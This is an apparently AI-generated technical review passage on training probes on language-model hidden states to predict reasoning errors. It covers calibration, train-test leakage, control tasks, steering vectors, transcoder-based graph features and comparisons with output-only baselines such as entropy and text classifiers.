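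In this experiment, reading intermediate layers added little information beyond what a few hundred final logits provided. The experiment tests image attributes in vision-language models, so it bears on reasoning failures only by analogy. An object's colour is part of the input and stays the same throughout the computation, whereas a reasoning error may involve an intermediate result that the model needs only briefly.

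Some evidence suggests that intermediate results appear at particular depths. To work out (3+4)×2 in one prediction, a model would probably compute 7 first, although 7 is in neither the prompt nor the answer. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that researchers using the Jacobian lens found the intermediate results of multi-step arithmetic in separate bands of layers, in the order the calculation requires. If the model computed 8 instead of 7, the mistake might be readable in the middle layers but much harder to recover from the final logits. A direct test would repeat the equal-size comparison on arithmetic problems and try to recover the wrong intermediate result.

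## Training probes on hidden states to predict failure

The logit lens shows only the parts of a hidden state that correspond to vocabulary tokens, but a sign of failing reasoning may not correspond to any token. A probe avoids this limit because researchers train it directly on hidden states from traces they know to be right or wrong.

### How to train a probe

Researchers first generate traces, with a token limit high enough for the model to finish. They then label each trace by comparing its answer with a reference. If answers vary in form, another model can label them, though it will make some errors. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o mini's labels matched those of human annotators on 91 to 95% of solutions to mathematics problems.

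Researchers then choose which layer and token to probe. Many studies use the last token, whose hidden state can draw on all the text before it. Middle layers often work best. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, trained a separate detector on each of Qwen2.5 7B's 28 layers, using short answers to questions about supplied passages. The AUROC was 0.77 for the token vectors that enter the first layer, peaked at 0.89 in the 18th layer and fell to 0.84 in the last. Earlier layers did better in Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers have to find the best layer for each model.

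A probe can use the average of the hidden states along the trace, or the extreme values that each dimension reaches, instead of the hidden state at a single token. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, the AUROCs from these two summaries differed by less than 0.01.

The usual classifier is a logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state and $p$ the predicted probability that the answer is wrong. Training looks for the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ that minimise

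$$-\frac1N\sum_i \big[y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big] + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a wrong trace and 0 for a correct one. The first term penalises confident mistakes and the second penalises large weights.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and there are four training traces. The weights $w = (1, -1)$ and bias $b = -1$ separate the traces that failed from those that succeeded.

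| Trace | Hidden state | Score | Predicted probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | (3, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Wrong | (5, 3) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Correct | (1, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Correct | (3, 3) | −1 | 0.27 |

The first number alone isn't enough to predict failure, since it is 3 in both a wrong and a correct trace. Subtracting the second number removes variation unrelated to failure. A new trace with the state (4, 2.5) has a score of 0.5, so its predicted probability of failure is 0.62.

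Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten would fit the training traces better, with probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.00005, which is why the penalty is necessary. Overfitting is much easier with real hidden states. With 1,000 traces and 4,096 numbers per state, some set of weights will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random.

The probabilities may also need calibration. Of the traces that a calibrated probe scores at 0.62, about 62% fail. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) groups similar predictions, measures the gap between the average prediction and the actual failure rate in each group, and averages these gaps, weighted by group size. The *Brier score* is the average of $(p_i - y_i)^2$. If the probabilities are poorly calibrated, researchers can rescale the scores using a separate set of questions. Rescaling doesn't change the AUROC as long as the scores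 stay in the same order.

The final test needs questions that were not used in any earlier step. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) extends this rule to calibration and the choice of thresholds. The rule also applies to the choice of layer. When Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, stopped using the test data to choose layers, their AUROCs fell by an average of 0.01 and at most 0.07.

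### Checking answers along the way

A reasoning model often reaches several candidate answers before it settles on one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each of these intermediate answers was correct. They tested six open-weight models: QwQ-32B, and five Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on traces from its R1 model. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

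The researchers cut each trace into chunks, starting a new one at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer in each chunk and compared it with the reference. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's final token. The probe either was linear or had one hidden layer of 16 or 32 units, and the linear version was good enough for many model and dataset pairs.

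Zhang and colleagues report that their probes reached AUROCs above 0.7 on new problems from the training dataset, although their table lists 0.67 for the 8B Llama model on KnowLogic. The probe for the 32B Qwen model scored above 0.9 on AIME, but that test used only 104 answers to 25 problems. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14.

Accuracy is a poor measure of the probes' performance because most intermediate answers in the easier datasets were correct. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the probe was 83% accurate, but it classified 99% of the correct answers and nearly all the wrong ones as correct.

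The next table shows how well the 8B Llama model's probes transferred between datasets, as AUROCs.

| Training data | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. Probes trained on mathematics did poorly on the logic dataset, KnowLogic, but part of the difficulty lies in KnowLogic itself, because the probe trained on it also did poorly on it and scored higher on all three mathematics datasets. Calibration transferred less well than ranking. The three transferred probes had an expected calibration error between 0.25 and 0.31 on AIME, so a threshold chosen on easier problems would be unreliable there.

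Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model wrote it. For the 8B Llama model on MATH, the probe's accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% at the halfway point, about 74% at 95% and 79% at the end. About 77% of the answers in the training data were correct, so always predicting "correct" might have been more accurate than the earlier predictions. The AUROC also rose towards the end of the chunk, which is better evidence that the hidden states become more informative as the model nears the answer.

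The same method worked much worse on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training a model on such traces strengthens the signal. But the probe had only one training example per problem from Llama, compared with about six from the reasoning model, so the smaller training set may explain part of the gap.

### Predicting success before the reasoning starts

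Afzal and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict from the prompt alone whether a model would solve a problem. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B attempted school exercises (Cn-k12), olympiad problems and multiple-choice algebra questions (AQuA). For each model and dataset, they assembled 10,000 training and 1,000 test problems, half of which the model had solved correctly, so guessing would score 50%. The probe was a neural network with three hidden layers. It read the hidden state at the last token, first of the prompt and then of progressively longer parts of the trace. The table shows its accuracy (%).

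| Model and dataset | Prompt only | Half the trace | 90% of the trace | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Llama, olympiad | 76.4 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Llama, Cn-k12 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 |
| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so many of the changes along the trace could be due to chance. The clearest jump came in the last tenth of Mistral's AQuA solutions. The text there may itself reveal the outcome, since Afzal and colleagues noticed that wrong solutions often suggested the question was faulty. They trained a separate probe for each dataset, so these results don't show whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another.

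A probe's prediction from the prompt may just reflect how hard the question is. Afzal and colleagues used greedy decoding, so each prompt led to one fixed trace. With random sampling, all attempts at a question share the same prompt state, so a probe on that state can't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

Chiu and Liu found evidence for this explanation in diffusion language models, which refine all their output tokens together over many steps. On most tasks, their probes at the first step did about as well as a probe on Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, given the same prompts. On a task of writing structured data, they used a probe's early scores to choose among five random starts for each prompt. This didn't improve results, so the scores probably reflected the difficulty of the prompt rather than the quality of the attempt.

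Researchers can remove the effect of question difficulty by comparing only answers to the same question. Sharma and colleagues call the resulting measure *within-question AUROC*. A probe that gives every answer to a question the same score gets exactly 0.5, however well its scores separate hard questions from easy ones.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) applied this test to Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. On synthetic logic questions, a probe on the first 48 tokens of traces that hadn't yet stated an answer had an ordinary AUROC of 0.758. In 73 pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt at the same question, it scored the correct attempt higher 74% of the time. The probe therefore picked up something about the individual attempt, though the sample is small and the same test on GSM8K was inconclusive.

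### Leaks and misleading labels

A probe can get a high score without detecting failing reasoning. One common cause is having the same question in the training and test data. Suppose a researcher samples ten answers to each question and assigns 75% of all answers to training at random. As Sharma and colleagues calculate, the chance that a question ends up on both sides is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.944.$$

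If answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can identify the question and predict failure from how often the model got it wrong in the training set. Sharma and colleagues trained detectors on Qwen2.5 7B with this kind of split and with one that kept each question's answers together. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, keeping the answers together lowered the AUROC of HARP, an existing detector, from 0.810 to 0.677, and that of their own detector from 0.911 to 0.793. Most of the drops on other datasets were smaller.

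Different questions about the same thing can also leak information between training and test data. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested a detector on questions about scientists, with several questions for each person. The detector's AUROC was 0.730 when all questions about a person were kept in the same set and 0.904 when they weren't.

Leakage between training and test data can push a probe's accuracy below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, a probe at layer 8 matched test examples to their near-copies in the training data and gave them the near-copies' labels, which were wrong. Its accuracy was 0.244, against 0.56 with the pairs kept together, so comparing layers by the random-split scores would have been misleading.

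The size of this effect depends on the data. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which used traces with deliberately corrupted steps, grouping by problem changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in five models. Researchers need to run the grouped test to know how large the effect is for a given dataset.

Token limits can make the labels wrong, and may have done so for Chen and colleagues. When Kirin allowed 224 new tokens on GSM8K, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers the scoring program could read were correct. The two percentages have slightly different bases, but many of the original "failures" were clearly unfinished solutions. A probe trained on those labels could succeed by predicting solution length. Afzal and colleagues stopped generation at 512 tokens, and Llama's olympiad solutions averaged 402, so some of the failures they recorded may also be unfinished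 solutions.

The text may also state the answer before the point where the probe is applied. Kirin's earlier tests cut each trace just before its "final answer" line, on the assumption that the probe would then be predicting the outcome. A later check found that 56% of the responses to a set of logic questions had already stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning, so the probe could have been evaluating a finished answer. On GSM8K, Kirin's program also cut the text where the correct number first appeared, so the length of the text depended on the label the probe was supposed to predict.

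Zhang and colleagues designed their main probe to check an answer after reading it, so its results aren't evidence that it can predict an error before it occurs. The probe is useful for deciding whether the model should stop reasoning. With a threshold of 0.85, it cut the 8B Llama model's token use on MATH by about 24%, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%.

### Control tasks

A strong classifier may do the task itself. For example, it could count the letters in a word from its spelling, or add 347 and 231 and reject a proposed answer of 588.

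Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech from its hidden state in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. If "dog" gets label 17, the probe can only get it right by recognising "dog" and memorising 17. They defined

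$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 point on the real task is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states contain anything the linear probe missed. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6, with an accuracy of 97.2% on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or units during training to prevent overfitting, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

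Low selectivity is ambiguous, as Barez and colleagues point out, because it doesn't show which features the probe relied on. Selectivity may also be low because the hidden states make the control task easy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that had learned little by itself in other tests still scored 74.5% on a control task, presumably because the hidden states already identified each word.

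Failure probes need a different control from probes that label words. A word probe can memorise random labels because the same words recur in the test data, but a failure probe should be tested on new questions, where memorised labels don't help. When Chiu and Liu shuffled their labels, the AUROC was 0.53 to 0.58 on every task. It exceeded 0.5 because they took the best result from many layers and output regions. Shuffling labels reveals this selection effect, but it can't rule out that the probe itself has learned to do arithmetic, which is less likely with a linear probe. A more informative control would assign random labels by a feature that recurs across questions, such as a token's position in the trace.

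### Readable information and used information

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their early-stopping result that reasoning models encode correctness but fail to use it. However, even a selective probe can only show that information is available, not whether the model uses it, and their probe doesn't show that the model has any mechanism for reading the signal.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention, such as the digit swap in Baeumel and colleagues' addition experiments. Kirin steered Ouro-RLTT along directions taken from probes, and separately gave extra passes through the layers to questions that a probe classified as hard. None of Kirin's attempts improved the model's answers.

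A failed attempt doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because a probe's weights may not match the difference between the classes. In the two-number example, the average wrong state is (4, 2) and the average correct state is (2, 2), so the averages differ only in the first number. The probe's weights are (1, −1) because subtracting the second number helps cancel irrelevant variation. Pushing a state along those weights would also change the second number, which is unrelated to failure.

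### Labelling states by what they cause

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, labelled hidden states by their effect when copied into another run. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each question twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once for only the answer. They then copied the hidden state at each token of the reasoning into the direct-answer run, at the last token of the prompt. If the model now answered correctly, they labelled the state *recovering*, and otherwise *failed*. The label depends on the direct answer, so a reasoning trace that ends in a wrong answer can still contain recovering states.

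Across 25 tasks in arithmetic, logic, language and other areas, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering. Linear probes identified these states on new questions with average AUROCs of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Recovery was more common at early tokens than at late ones, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting a state's position. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and these scored only 0.55 and 0.53. The real probes averaged 0.66 and 0.63 on tasks they hadn't been trained on. Transfer was weakest between arithmetic and other kinds of task.

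Mehrafarin and Konstas then averaged each question's recovering states and subtracted half the average of its failed states. They rotated the last prompt state of the direct-answer run to point in the resulting direction before the model generated any text. They used averages rather than probe weights because the two point in quite different directions. The median cosine similarity between the weights and the pattern that separates the classes was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, where 1 means the same direction.

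| Average accuracy (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46 | 52 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69 | 77 |
| Direct answer, rotated to the question's own direction | 85 | 86 |
| Direct answer, rotated to the average failed state | 9 | 16 |
| Direct answer, rotated to a direction averaged over the task | 46 | 50 |

The rotation changed the answers, so these directions do affect what the model computes. But choosing them required the answer key. Each trace supplied about 200 states, and keeping those that led to the right answer is like making 200 attempts and selecting the successes, so the result can't fairly be compared with a single ordinary attempt. On a yes-or-no question, a state that just pushed the model towards "yes" would count as recovering whenever the answer was yes. The arithmetic results are harder to explain this way, because the model is unlikely to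 produce the right number by chance. On GSM8K, the rotation raised Llama's direct-answer accuracy from 9% to 86%.

The experiment also doesn't show that the original reasoning used these states in the same way, since the copied state acts in a different context. It doesn't provide a way to correct errors on new questions either. When Mehrafarin and Konstas tried to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, accuracy didn't improve.

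### Steering error detection

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for a direction related to noticing mistakes. They inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3+4=6, at the start of a model's reasoning and let it continue. On GSM8K, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78% of cases. Without an inserted error, they gave a right answer after a wrong conclusion in at most 1.9% of cases.

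For each question, Phan and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the final answer in a run with an inserted error and a run without it. They used only pairs in which both final answers were correct. A linear probe distinguished the two kinds of run with an AUROC of at least 0.996. This is far better than the results for naturally occurring failures, but the task was easier because one group of traces always contained an inserted error. The probe could have been detecting the error itself or its conflict with the final answer. Phan and colleagues argue that the inserted text alone doesn't explain the result, because hidden states also differed between runs that recovered from the error and runs that didn't. However, those runs also differ in whether the final answer contradicts the reasoning.

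The average difference between the two kinds of run is their *critique vector* $v$. Read through the logit lens, Qwen3 4B's vector favours tokens such as "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually". To steer a model, they added a multiple of it to the hidden state at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

They then asked models to find the faulty step in written solutions. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 raised the share of errors found on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions, by about 5 percentage points. On BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers other kinds of reasoning, the share Qwen3 4B found rose from 52% to 56%. Negative values of $\alpha$ generally lowered the share found on both datasets.

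Steering therefore shows that the vector can influence error detection, but not that the models normally use this direction to detect errors or that the direction represents nothing else. Adding the vector may partly make a model more likely to reject any solution, since Qwen3 4B also rejected more correct ones. That can't be the whole effect, because the F1 score, which covers both faulty and correct solutions, rose too.

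The benefit was much less consistent on ordinary problems without inserted errors. Phan and colleagues tested four models on four mathematics benchmarks. Adding the vector raised accuracy in seven of the 16 combinations, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in two. Several of the gains on AIME amount to one extra problem out of 30. Qwen3 4B's score on GSM8K rose from 57.7% to 62.9%, but the same model scored 96% on GSM8K elsewhere in the study. Differences in how the answers were generated or scored could explain the low baseline, so it is hard to tell whether the 5-point gain reflects better reasoning.

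## Whether hidden states add to the best output-only baseline

A probe can predict failures well yet add no new information, because trace length, token probabilities or the question itself may predict the same failures. The value of internal access therefore depends on how much it improves on an *output-only baseline*, the best predictor that anyone could build without the monitored model's hidden states. Published estimates of this improvement range from below zero to more than 0.2 AUROC, largely because researchers have used baselines of very different strength.

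### What the text already determines

In one sense, the gain is always zero, because for any given model the text determines the hidden states. Let $X$ be the text so far, $\phi(X)$ the hidden states, and $Y$ whether the final answer will be wrong. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

$$I(\phi(X);Y) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Since different texts lead to different hidden states, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, the two sides are equal. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the hidden states.

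Random sampling doesn't change this, because the model computes the hidden states before it draws the remaining tokens, so the states contain no information about those draws. An outside observer doesn't need the weights either. The weights are the same for every trace, so an observer with enough labelled traces could in principle learn which texts lead to failure.

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, however. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the original, but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. They therefore define *usable information* relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the observer is able to use, such as all logistic regressions:

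$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\ln f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that a predictor assigns to the actual outcome, so $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that the family can achieve using $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest it can achieve without $X$.

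Suppose a solution has two steps where the model may drop a minus sign, and two dropped signs cancel out. If all four combinations are equally likely, the answer is wrong in the two cases with exactly one dropped sign. A logistic regression that receives one indicator for each step can do no better than predict 0.5 every time, so the usable information is zero, although the indicators fully determine the outcome. Now suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 when the current sign is wrong and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression on that number predicts every outcome, so the usable information is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, because the model's computation has made the same information easier to use.

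A predictor that could multiply the two indicators would do equally well without the hidden state. In general, hidden states can add less as the text-only predictor becomes more capable, and they add nothing if $\mathcal V$ includes every possible function. A gain over word counts may therefore disappear when the baseline is a language model trained to read the same text.

### How to measure the gain

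The usual approach is to subtract the baseline's score from the probe's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this can be misleading when the two detect different things. They train one predictor on the baseline features $B$ alone and another on the baseline features and hidden states together:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf 0]).$$

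The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length. With log loss as the performance measure, the gain estimates the *conditional* usable information, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,\phi(X))$. In their own test on the language model RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that information about words' parts of speech faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the individual word vectors had faded.

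For failure detection too, hidden states can add much more to the baseline than the difference between their separate scores. In one of Kirin's experiments, hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.683 and the baseline alone had 0.681, a difference of 0.002. Combining them raised the AUROC to 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline.

When a probe combines hidden states with baseline features, the hidden states can outweigh the baseline, because there may be thousands of hidden-state numbers and only a handful of baseline features. Kirin's earlier probes compressed both together with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. With 24,576 hidden-state numbers, the baseline features kept only about 0.01% of the weight, so the "combined" probe was practically a probe on hidden states alone. Later versions compress only the hidden states and then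 add the baseline features.

### A large gain over entropy

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reports one of the largest gains. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each attempted 1,500 problems from MATH, half from difficulty levels 1 and 2 and half from levels 4 and 5. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden states at the four most recent tokens, compressed with PCA. Its AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. The best baseline combined next-token entropy with the length of the text so far. After eight tokens, it reached 0.59, more than 0.21 below the probe. After about 32 tokens, the gap was 0.39.

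The data split seems sound. David used 80% of the traces for training and 20% for testing. Greedy decoding produced only one trace per problem, so no problem could appear in both sets.

The baseline is very weak, though. All traces in the eight-token comparison are the same length at that point, so the length feature can't rank them, leaving only entropy. The baseline also omits difficulty, which is unusually informative here because the dataset has no problems from the middle level. Qwen solved 85.1% of the problems in the easy half and 32.1% of those in the hard half, so about 82% of its wrong answers were on hard problems and 73% of its correct answers were on easy ones. Predicting errors from difficulty alone would give an AUROC of about 0.77, the average of those two shares.

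David also tested the probe separately on the easy and hard halves. After four tokens, the AUROC was 0.77 on the easy half and 0.72 on the hard half, so the probe was detecting more than which half a problem belonged to. But each half still contains two difficulty levels and a range of topics, and the probe could use those differences. If the split preserved the proportions, the easy test set also had only about 22 wrong answers, which gives its AUROC a margin of error of roughly 0.12.

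The labels are also doubtful because generation stopped at 512 tokens, a limit that 566 of the 1,500 traces reached. At the solve rates above, Qwen had about 621 wrong answers. If the 566 traces are Qwen's and most were marked wrong because they were unfinished, the probe may mainly have predicted which solutions would be long. That could be largely predictable from the question's wording, before any reasoning starts.

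### Probes that did worse than the energy score

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, simple probes showed no visible improvement over the best output-only baseline. Llama 3.1 8B evaluated Boolean and arithmetic expressions and solved GSM8K problems, and the detectors judged each step. A larger Llama model labelled the steps, and the researchers discarded all steps after the first wrong one. The table gives AUROCs. The energy score requires the full logits.

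| Detector | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top token | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.549 |
| Entropy | 0.536 | 0.600 | 0.567 |
| Energy score | 0.511 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Linear probe | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Small neural-network probe | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| Features of the computational graph | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

The last row shows their own method, which needs a modified copy of the model. They trained a *transcoder* for each layer's MLP. A transcoder imitates the MLP's output using a small number of active "features", which tend to be easier to interpret than the original neurons. Each transcoder had 131,072 features, of which at most 128 were active at once.

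After replacing the MLPs with transcoders, the researchers ran the model to the end of a reasoning step. They then worked backwards from the most likely next tokens to calculate how much each active feature and input token had contributed. This gives a graph that connects input tokens, features and output tokens, and shows how strongly each influences the others. They removed the weaker nodes and connections, for instance keeping only those responsible for 80% of the total influence.

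A classifier made of many decision trees then received a numerical summary of the graph, including the number of active features at each layer, how strongly they activated, the density of the connections, and the length of the shortest path from the input to the output. The summary did not include which concept each feature represented.

Zhao and colleagues say their method takes orders of magnitude more compute than ordinary detectors, and they present it as a research tool. With 4,096 numbers going in and out of each MLP, the transcoders have about 34 billion weights in total, four times as many as the model. They trained the transcoders on a 10-billion-token dataset using 32 H200 GPUs, and every reasoning step then needs its own graph.

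Hidden states may still contain information about errors despite the weak probe results, since the graph comes from the same model's internals. The type of classifier doesn't explain the gap between the probes and the graph, because a logistic regression on the graph features scored 0.895 on arithmetic and 0.738 on GSM8K. The probes used the average hidden state over a step, while the graph described the computation at the step's last token. This difference doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because a probe on the last token did slightly worse than one on the average.

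The choice of layer suggests that something went wrong with the probes. For Boolean expressions and GSM8K, the best validation results came from layer 0, the token vectors that enter the model. These vectors contain no context, so averaging them amounts to counting words. A shortage of errors may be the cause, since only about 250 of the 126,624 Boolean steps were wrong and the validation set was small.

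The comparison between the graph and the energy score is uneven too. The energy score is one number that needs no training, while Zhao and colleagues trained the graph classifier on examples from the same task. When they trained it on arithmetic and tested it on GSM8K, its AUROC fell to 0.570, below the energy score's 0.626. When they trained it on GSM8K and tested it on arithmetic, it scored 0.551, against 0.765 for the energy score. They also didn't test the energy score and the graph features together, so we don't know how much the graph features add to the energy score, which is the gain in Hewitt and colleagues' sense.

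The Boolean and arithmetic tasks have a much stronger output-only baseline. To check the labels, Zhao and colleagues had the model write the simplified expression after each step, and a program compared its value with that of the original expression. They kept only the steps on which the program and the larger Llama model agreed. The program therefore matches every remaining label without using the model's internals, and no white-box detector could improve on it.

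The graph is more useful for explaining an error than for detecting one. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The graph showed one highly active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues switched that feature off, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected a second error by strengthening a multiplication feature. Two selected examples don't show how often this would work, but the researchers couldn't have found either repair from any of the output scores.

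### Adding the question to the baseline

Kirin first reported a large gain over a weak baseline, then made the baseline stronger. The early probe from the previous section used hidden states averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens. The first set had 599 logic questions, each asking whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The table compares predictors on the same held-out traces.

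| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean and minimum log probability of the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B reading the same text | 0.552 |
| Weighted counts of words and short character strings | 0.641 |
| Length of the prompt and depth of the proof | 0.686 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large reading the same text | 0.770 |

The hidden states are therefore 0.243 better or slightly worse, depending on the baseline. DeBERTa, a language model built for reading text rather than generating it, has no access to the monitored model's internals. Its high score depends on how the traces are labelled. Some traces state more than one final answer, and the original labels used the last. When Kirin used the first instead, 77 of 1,745 labels changed and DeBERTa fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777.

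Kirin then ran a new analysis, fixed in advance, on 1,164 harder questions. The baseline combined token log probabilities with six properties of each question: the length of the prompt, the depth of the proof, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. The baseline scored 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Combining them gave a gain of 0.053, with a 95% interval of −0.006 to 0.109.

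The interval may or may not include zero, depending on the arbitrary order in which the software assigns questions to cross-validation groups. It excluded zero in 16 of 31 random orders. But this baseline is stricter than any that a real monitor could use, because it uses the correct option, which the monitor wouldn't know. On 2,000 GSM8K problems, the hidden states added 0.059 to a baseline with question features, with an interval of −0.039 to 0.156. A modest gain is plausible on both tasks, but neither result establishes one.

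The probe may detect more than difficulty, despite the similar scores. Two predictors can have the same AUROC while making different mistakes, and here the combination scored higher than either alone. Comparing attempts at the same question is a more direct way to find out what else the probe detects.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

Suppose a model attempts two questions ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A probe that recognises only the question gives every attempt at the same question the same failure score, with a higher score for the second question. Its AUROC over all twenty attempts is 0.90, because nine of the ten wrong attempts are at the second question and nine of the ten correct ones are at the first, but its within-question AUROC is only 0.5.

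The drop can be large in practice. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe on complete solutions by Qwen2.5 3B to competition problems. Its AUROC was 0.953 on 200 new problems, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five sampled answers. To control for difficulty, they sampled five attempts at each of 50 problems, and 18 problems had both correct and wrong attempts. On these, the wrong attempts' scores were higher by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, this would correspond to an AUROC of

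$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.55}{\sqrt2}\right) \approx 0.65,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. By the same conversion, the other three models in their table had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.69. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the wrong attempts actually had lower scores, though with only 14 mixed problems the difference could be chance.

Yuan and colleagues also found that a probe on the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.787, against 0.590 for a classifier using weighted word counts from the same step. They conclude that the model's text conceals its errors. But weighted word counts represent mathematics poorly, so the gap shows only the limits of this text classifier.

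Kirin's within-question result, 74% of 73 pairs ranked correctly (95% interval 64 to 83%), is stronger evidence because the test also included better text classifiers. The pairs came from 43 questions in the second set. The baseline of log probabilities and question features ranked only 52% correctly, but the word-count classifier ranked 75% correctly and DeBERTa 72%, so the difference was also detectable from the text.

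They seem to have detected something related to how soon the model would state its final answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the second set, the wrong attempt stated its final answer first. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest. This is consistent with the model answering too soon when it goes wrong, and its wording may show this within the first 48 tokens.

The result hasn't replicated elsewhere so far. The probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs on another version of the same model. Both intervals include 50%.

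Another limitation of within-question tests is that they can use only questions the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. This excludes the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, in which the model gets a question wrong every time. A probe's within-question score therefore doesn't show whether it can detect those errors.

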